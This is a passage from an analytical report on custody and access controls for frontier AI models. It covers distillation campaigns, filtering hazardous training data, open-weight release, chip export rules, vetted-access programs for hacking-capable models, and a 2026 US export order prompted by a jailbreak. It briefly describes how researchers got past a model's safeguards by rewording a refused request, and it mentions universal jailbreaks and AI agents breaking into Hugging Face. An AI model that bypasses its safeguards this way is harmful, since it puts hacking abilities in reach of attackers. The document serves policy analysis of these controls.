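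Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

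The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account on average, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. If the average answer was 4,000 characters long, which is a guess, the whole campaign extracted about 600 gigabytes of text, roughly nine times the size of the gpt-oss file. A cap on outgoing data cannot prevent this without cutting off paying customers, because the company sells the answers.

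Anthropic can count exchanges more precisely than an Army supply point can count spent rounds, but the count does not show which exchanges are losses. In one of the company's examples, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Any customer might send that prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

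Some people did not know that their words had reached Claude. The Hacker News reports that several developers sent Claude their own models' conversations with users and trained on its replies. Others bought transcripts from proxy operators who had saved them without the users' consent. Checking the account holder's identity would reveal little about these people.

American security agencies support the main accusation. In a joint September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. They also say that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable hosted models. If so, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, gained abilities from a model that Anthropic had kept on its own computers. It probably lacks most of the original's safeguards, since Anthropic expects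 distilled models to lose them.

How much distillation contributed to China's progress is less certain. The published figures count requests to American models and do not measure how much the answers helped, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out. The advisory gets at least one date wrong, since it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by the middle of 2025, although both came out later that year. Developers also regularly distill their own large models into smaller ones, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

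How DeepSeek succeeded matters for chip policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats its success as evidence that developers can work around a chip shortage with better algorithms and designs. Anthropic argues that much of this apparent innovation was distilled from American models, and that distillation on such a scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips still works. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Both explanations could be partly right, and either would shorten the delay that a developer gains by guarding its weights.

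The agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. Altering the answers could make them less useful for training, but it could also give an honest customer worse answers without warning if the company suspects the wrong account.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since custody can fail, a developer may prefer to make a model that is less dangerous in anyone's hands. The standard's first choice of remedy is to eliminate a hazard by choosing a different material. The nearest equivalent for a model is to leave dangerous content out of its training data.

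O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Other versions sent flagged documents to a classifier for further review. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train a model.

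The team then asked the models harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder of two question formats, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added after training, but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject. This is probably because later safeguards mostly hide knowledge that remains in the weights, whereas a filtered model never acquired it.

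Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the questions came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made using supplied text harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the right text may get little extra help from a model. This is less reassuring for a long project than for simple facts, because the model might explain the text, connect it with other sources and correct mistakes.

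Ten thousand steps is also not a high barrier in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to do that could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be scarcer than computing power. The harmless material used in the experiment and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 by its creators' account, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, and the result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

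OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only some of the biology data from training does not make a model worse at biology. The company filtered the training data for hazardous biology and used only about half of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss nevertheless did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. If many documents contain the same fact, a model can still learn it after half of them are removed.

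Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking depends heavily on understanding programs and persisting through long tasks, and a coding model without those abilities would not be very useful.

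Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they tested the result. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. People who download a model would benefit from something like the data card that the Army keeps for each lot of shells.

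### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights begin with what people can do with a model they own. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Krikorian writes that owning the model "is the whole idea", and that none of these groups could have rented what they needed.

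The same report presents open release as a defense against concentrated power. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, traces its origin to one company's attempt to control access to the web, and it sees a handful of AI companies in a similar position today. On this view, the ability to withdraw a model from every user at once is dangerous, because whoever has it can use it for bad reasons as well as good ones.

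Others defend open models on security grounds. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, wants policymakers to preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. A hospital or small company may not qualify for special access to the best hosted model, or may be unwilling to send its data to another company. Open weights also make independent safety research easier. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that other researchers could study how filtering affects them.

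An article in Just Security objects to export controls on open models because developers would have to check the identity of every user, which would destroy open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

These arguments are persuasive for most models. A speech model for Māori or a program that recognizes sick plants is of almost no use to an attacker, so irreversible release carries little risk. The arguments are weaker for a model that can break into well-defended networks, because its release helps attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can undo it if attackers turn out to benefit more. Supporters can reply that a ban in one country would leave people there dependent on models published elsewhere. This is a practical objection to American restrictions, since the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese.

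In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open models in response to the distillation campaigns. An industry campaign opposed the restrictions, and according to Mozilla, Washington had decided against a ban by September. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would have been a terrible idea but argues that open models should not be exempt from other rules. It proposes requiring every developer to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to do nearly all of that work before release.

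### From controlling weights to controlling chips

The United States did once issue a rule on the weights themselves, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It put certain closed models' weights under export control, along with advanced chips, but exempted weights that a developer had published. A company might therefore have needed a license to send its weights to a data center abroad, but not to post comparable weights online. The exemption has a legal logic, because a license cannot restrict what everybody already has, but it left publication uncontrolled even though publication is harder to undo than a transfer to a data center.

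The government never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally did so in November 2026. The new rule concentrates on computing power. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing to a company based in Macau or a restricted country such as China. A data center that starts serving such a company later also needs a license. Exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand require one in most cases too, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere.

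Controlling chips restores some of what custody provides, because officials can count chips, inspect them and notice when some are missing. The bureau wants to prevent restricted companies from running advanced models as well as training them. Once a model's weights are public, the limit on running it is the one that matters, because companies no longer need to train the model themselves.

Companies that host open-weight models are another point of control. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Many people who use open weights never download them, so a hosting company could monitor their requests, block dangerous ones and stop offering a model that proved hazardous.

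Controls on chips and hosting companies give officials little power over a single user with a suitable computer. The larger gpt-oss model can run on one high-end chip, and a person who wanted its help with a laboratory problem would need nothing more. Large operations are easier to limit. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board behind the Hugging Face break-in, and running that many copies of a strong downloaded model would require many chips or a company willing to rent them out.

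## Claude Mythos and access for vetted users

An army controls where it stores its shells and who may handle them. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can attempt something similar by choosing who may use the model. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to sell to everyone.

### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five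 million times without catching the flaw.

A software flaw becomes much more dangerous when somebody writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

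Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defense, including searching their own and open-source code for flaws and running penetration tests (authorized attacks that reveal a system's weaknesses). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and asked partners to share what they learned where they could. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

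By May 22, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' counts, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to assess, since outside security firms reviewed many of the results.

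| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 |
| Genuine flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a fix | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that maintainers asked to receive without review. About nine in ten of the reviewed findings were genuine. Maintainers had fixed only 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced fixes, but some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

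On June 2, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet its security requirements first, and that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. The program then had roughly 200 members. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

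### Uninvited users on the first day

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group gathered information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They also used information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training company.

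The group almost certainly reached the model, because its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It is less certain what they did with it, because SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the claim that they avoided cybersecurity work to one unnamed person. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment, and said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* points out that Anthropic had not confirmed how many people got in or for how long. On April 23, Fortune reported that the group still had access.

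No report suggests that the group obtained the weights. This case therefore differs from the theft of a rifle, because Anthropic could close the route without finding the people who had used it. But it first had to know about the route, and its public statement refers to a report from outside. It is unclear whether its own monitoring had already detected the group.

Some leaks are likely in any program with thousands of users. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) cites a Fortune report that thousands of people at about 40 partner companies had access. Suppose, for illustration, that each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a login during a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 2 percent for a team of 25 and 95 percent for 3,000 people (1 − 0.999^3,000). Better screening lowers the chance per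 person, but a program large enough to reach most defenders also needs a way to detect leaks quickly.

### One model in two forms

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a Mythos-level model. It released one a week later, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months after the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient.

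Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose classifiers passed risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, for which Anthropic had lifted the safeguards on hacking. Classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions, so most customers got essentially the same performance as Glasswing members. Anthropic kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November.

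The split changed the purpose of vetting. In April, Anthropic used it to decide who could use the model at all. From June, anyone could send requests to the model, and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards for vetted users. Anyone who jailbroke Fable might gain the abilities reserved for vetted users without applying, so the restriction on Mythos could be only as strong as Fable's classifiers. The dispute over the June export order came to center on those classifiers.

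In August, Anthropic added a way to benefit from Mythos without using it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of the Claude Security product could have Mythos scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not ask it for an exploit. Similarly, an infantry unit can ask gunners to fire without handling a shell itself. The Claude Security arrangement is probably the best one for a hospital or water company that mainly needs its software fixed, but it does not help a researcher who needs to ask the model unusual questions.

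### Verification in late 2026

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, and security professionals have been able to apply for one of them since October 6. Each level covers Claude Mythos and recent versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Glasswing members move to the highest level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
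| Typical work | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews take longer because of demand | None |

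Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their registration details and describe their work. For the upper two levels, they must also attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. A company whose own staff attack its systems to test them (a red team) must provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

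Approval normally covers an organization's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model on behalf of clients needs separate permission, and Anthropic does not yet approve products in which clients can write their own prompts. Some activities are forbidden at every level, including destroying data on a mass scale and carrying out attacks that cause physical damage.

By default, Anthropic keeps all Mythos traffic for 30 days, partly because some attacks can be seen only across many requests. Some business customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers in the program can keep that agreement for now. Anthropic plans to run automated checks on records that customers store themselves, but that system was not yet generally available in November. Until it is, Anthropic has less evidence about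 what those customers do with a model that has fewer safeguards than usual.

OpenAI started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue relaxes safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and individuals can apply if they pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red is for organizations that do penetration testing and write exploits, and it includes models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

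OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out advanced hacking requests in the company's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Most of the barrier was the general model's refusal training, which Blue left in place. For the riskiest work, OpenAI therefore gives approved organizations a different model, while Anthropic gives them the same model with fewer safeguards.

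### Compared with screening ammunition handlers

The armed forces screen each person who has access to ammunition, while these programs mainly screen an organization and the person who applies on its behalf. An administrator can then add colleagues, and on Anthropic's Team plans Defense Access automatically applies to every user. An employer that has attested to background checks may well do them properly, but it does not answer to Anthropic as a commander answers to the Army. If it neglects them, it mainly risks losing its access.

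The Army also issues ammunition for a particular exercise, and the unit has to certify what it fired and return the rest, but approval for Mythos covers a kind of work for as long as the approval lasts. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each test in advance, though the model can rarely verify this from a request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request to test an exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered safer checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack. The request did not show who owned the server, which determines whether the test is routine maintenance or a crime.

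OpenAI comes somewhat closer to issuing ammunition for a task, because its coding tool, Codex, has a Daybreak switch that is off by default. Users turn it on when they need it, but they can use it again without accounting for what they did with it last time.

Neither company's published rules set a date for rechecking a member's background. Anthropic makes some login keys expire after seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works but does not show whether its owner is still trustworthy. Continuous monitoring partly makes up for the lack of rechecks, provided that somebody reviews the results in time. Anthropic can usually examine what a member asked the model to do, which is more than armed forces normally know about the use of a single shell. Staff at an ammunition supply point learn how many shells a unit used.

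Access to a model is also easier to withdraw than munitions, because there are no unused shells to collect. Anthropic may withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. However, a user who loses access can still keep, copy or sell any exploits the model has already written, because they are ordinary files.

### Defenders who are left out

Screening excludes honest people as well as attackers. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) describes an embarrassing result in April, when the uninvited group had the model and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not.

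The safeguards also affect people outside the programs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July break-in. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue fixes that problem. It can help only defenders who apply in advance, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face within 13 hours, and even Anthropic's fastest approval has a two-day target.

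Independent researchers can generally apply only for the lower level of either program, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent example of its work. These rules make it harder for an attacker to get access through a fake company, but they also delay honest new firms.

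Some organizations may fail vetting because of where they are or whom they serve. In an October version of its program page, Anthropic said it considers whether a government could compel an organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible precautions against diversion, but a hospital's security team could be refused because of its country's laws, even though the hospital would be no less vulnerable to attack.

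Some people outside the first group objected, but Willison, an independent software developer, considered the risks credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off". His view depended partly on the delay being short and on Anthropic's stated aim of making such models widely available.

### A company as gatekeeper

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, argues against deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and proposes objective criteria and automated identity checks. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organizations to which Anthropic gave access.

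The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic now publishes criteria and accepts applications, including from individuals. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves plenty of room for judgment. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers at first. An identity check cannot establish what a person intends, so any developer will probably rely more on discretion as its models become more dangerous.

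When the US government licensed encryption software, judges objected to the vague criteria and the lack of deadlines and court review. Anthropic's program does better on criteria and deadlines, at least for ordinary applications. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's published rules offer no appeal outside the company. The First Amendment restrains governments, so Daniel Bernstein's argument against the export rules would not help someone rejected by a private company.

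Anthropic both sells the model and decides who qualifies for access, and its choices can affect competition among its customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners and could use Mythos Preview while some rivals waited. No evidence shows that Anthropic chose partners to favor them, and widely used security software is an obvious place to start. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be better suited to run large security projects of this kind. In late 2026, Anthropic still made most of the access decisions, and the US government took part in reviews for the highest level.

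### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI had GPT-5.6-Cyber by August and announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). On one hacking test, Anthropic lists a score of 61 percent for GPT-6 Cyber and 61.7 percent for its own Mythos 5.1, but the scores are only roughly comparable because the companies used different tasks. OpenAI also restricts its model, so vetted users' head start depends more on how soon open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI found that these models lag by six to seven months in hacking, which would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026.

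Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so seven months is ample time to fix a single flaw. It may not be enough time to fix thousands of flaws in projects run by a few volunteers, or to protect the many users who install updates late. Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million in credits for open-source security, which addresses part of this problem.

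Meanwhile, the restricted models keep improving. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent on a test of rediscovering known flaws and that Mythos 5.2, about two months later, scored 89.6 percent. Vetting can therefore remain useful for the newest model even after equivalents of an older one become public.

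## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department held Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export control. The order came three days after their release, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The encryption rules of the 1990s dealt with programs that anyone could copy, and the government never managed to take PGP away from people who already had it. It could do so with Fable and Mythos because customers used them remotely, without having their own copies.

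### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | The White House sets up a voluntary review of advanced models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| June 26 | The department lets a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 |
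| June 30 | The department withdraws the license requirement |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. After the government learned of the finding, officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

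Anthropic kept the models running until it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required a license before the company could provide either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The requirement covered foreign citizens living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

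Two weeks later, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (the figure is from Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline for another few days. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the department knew who would be using it.

### Treating access as an export

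American export law covers information as well as goods. Under its deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls for the Commerce Department, can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

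Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a license requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown considers that scope unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services.

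A harder question is what Anthropic exports when someone abroad sends Fable a prompt and gets an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possible answers:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but they never leave the servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers.
- **The outputs.** An answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make or use a controlled item.
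- **Access to the running model.** Anthropic's description of the order suggests that the department meant this, and it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

Some evidence supports the concern about outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute in which models from four American developers each produced information that probably fell under the arms export rules, in at least one category of weapon. The researchers used plain questions and no jailbreaks. But Lutnick named the two models in his letter without identifying any controlled item that their answers might help someone build.

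The bureau had taken the opposite position on access for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under the controls. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

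The government could reply that distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of, turns access into a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, so the mere possibility of extraction should not count as a release. This analogy is persuasive for a customer who asks Fable a few questions, but less so for an operation that collects 151 million answers, as the Alibaba-linked campaign did. Even so, the distillation argument would support a limit on suspicious bulk use better than a ban on every foreigner.

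No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the suit after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of the firm's lawyers says the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open, so the department could send a similar letter to another developer and defend it with the same untested legal theory.

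### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so the government's case must be drawn from what officials said afterward. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, gave the first account the next day. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, answered questions from the House Committee on Foreign Affairs (S&P Global, 2026).

| Question | Government officials | Anthropic |
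|---|---|---|
| What could the jailbreak do? | It got past the guardrails between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities (Sacks) | It exposed a few simple software flaws and no abilities unique to Mythos |
| What happened before the order? | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Sacks) | Officials described the jailbreak verbally and gave no specific details of their security concern |
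| What was the basis for the decision? | The government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model (Kessler) | The discovery of one narrow jailbreak |
| Was the process adequate? | Letters of this kind need no formal approval from other departments (Kessler) | A power to block unsafe models should come from a clear and fair process set by law |

The government's case is stronger than its silence on technical details might suggest. Fable's safeguards were all that kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. When a major technology company demonstrated a way to bypass them, officials could not have known by the end of the day how far the method extended. The Army suspends ammunition lots on the same reasoning. Sacks described the control as a reluctant measure that would end after Anthropic fixed the problem.

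Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, every leading developer would have to stop releasing models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give this some support. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It could still reasonably have held the most capable model to a stricter standard, but it published none.

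Much of the technical evidence comes only from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable. Anthropic is also the only source for the claims that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable and that nationality was impossible to check in time. The same is true of the claim that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If this last claim is right, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

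Anthropic's account also became less favorable to the company in one respect. On June 12, Anthropic described only minor, already known flaws. On June 30, it added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, though it said that all eight other models it tested could do the same.

Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist, described the Amazon researchers' report in an open letter covered by Fortune (2026). By her account, Fable refused one version of a request about flawed code but answered a more innocent-sounding one, and the researchers then did further work by hand. This fits Anthropic's description of a narrow jailbreak but does not confirm how other models performed.

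The order looks disproportionate to this jailbreak on the published evidence, but that is no reason to trust the developer's judgment next time. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi criticized how the government acted but expects that some company will eventually insist a model is fine and be badly wrong.

### The promised process

On June 26, the day Mythos partially returned, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no export order required it. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic also wanted a general process, and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

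The June 2 executive order had already outlined a process in which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. But according to HSF Kramer's July article, agencies had still not published the procedures, the standards or the definition of a covered model. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By mid-July, the process therefore consisted of voluntary promises, and a company that did not cooperate could receive another letter.

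Early review might not have prevented the June dispute. CEPA, a policy research organization, points out that the American and British governments had both tested Fable before its release. An agreed rule for handling problems found after release would have been more useful. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish a control based on technical measures, which would at least let every developer see what level of ability concerned the government.

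### Why everyone lost access

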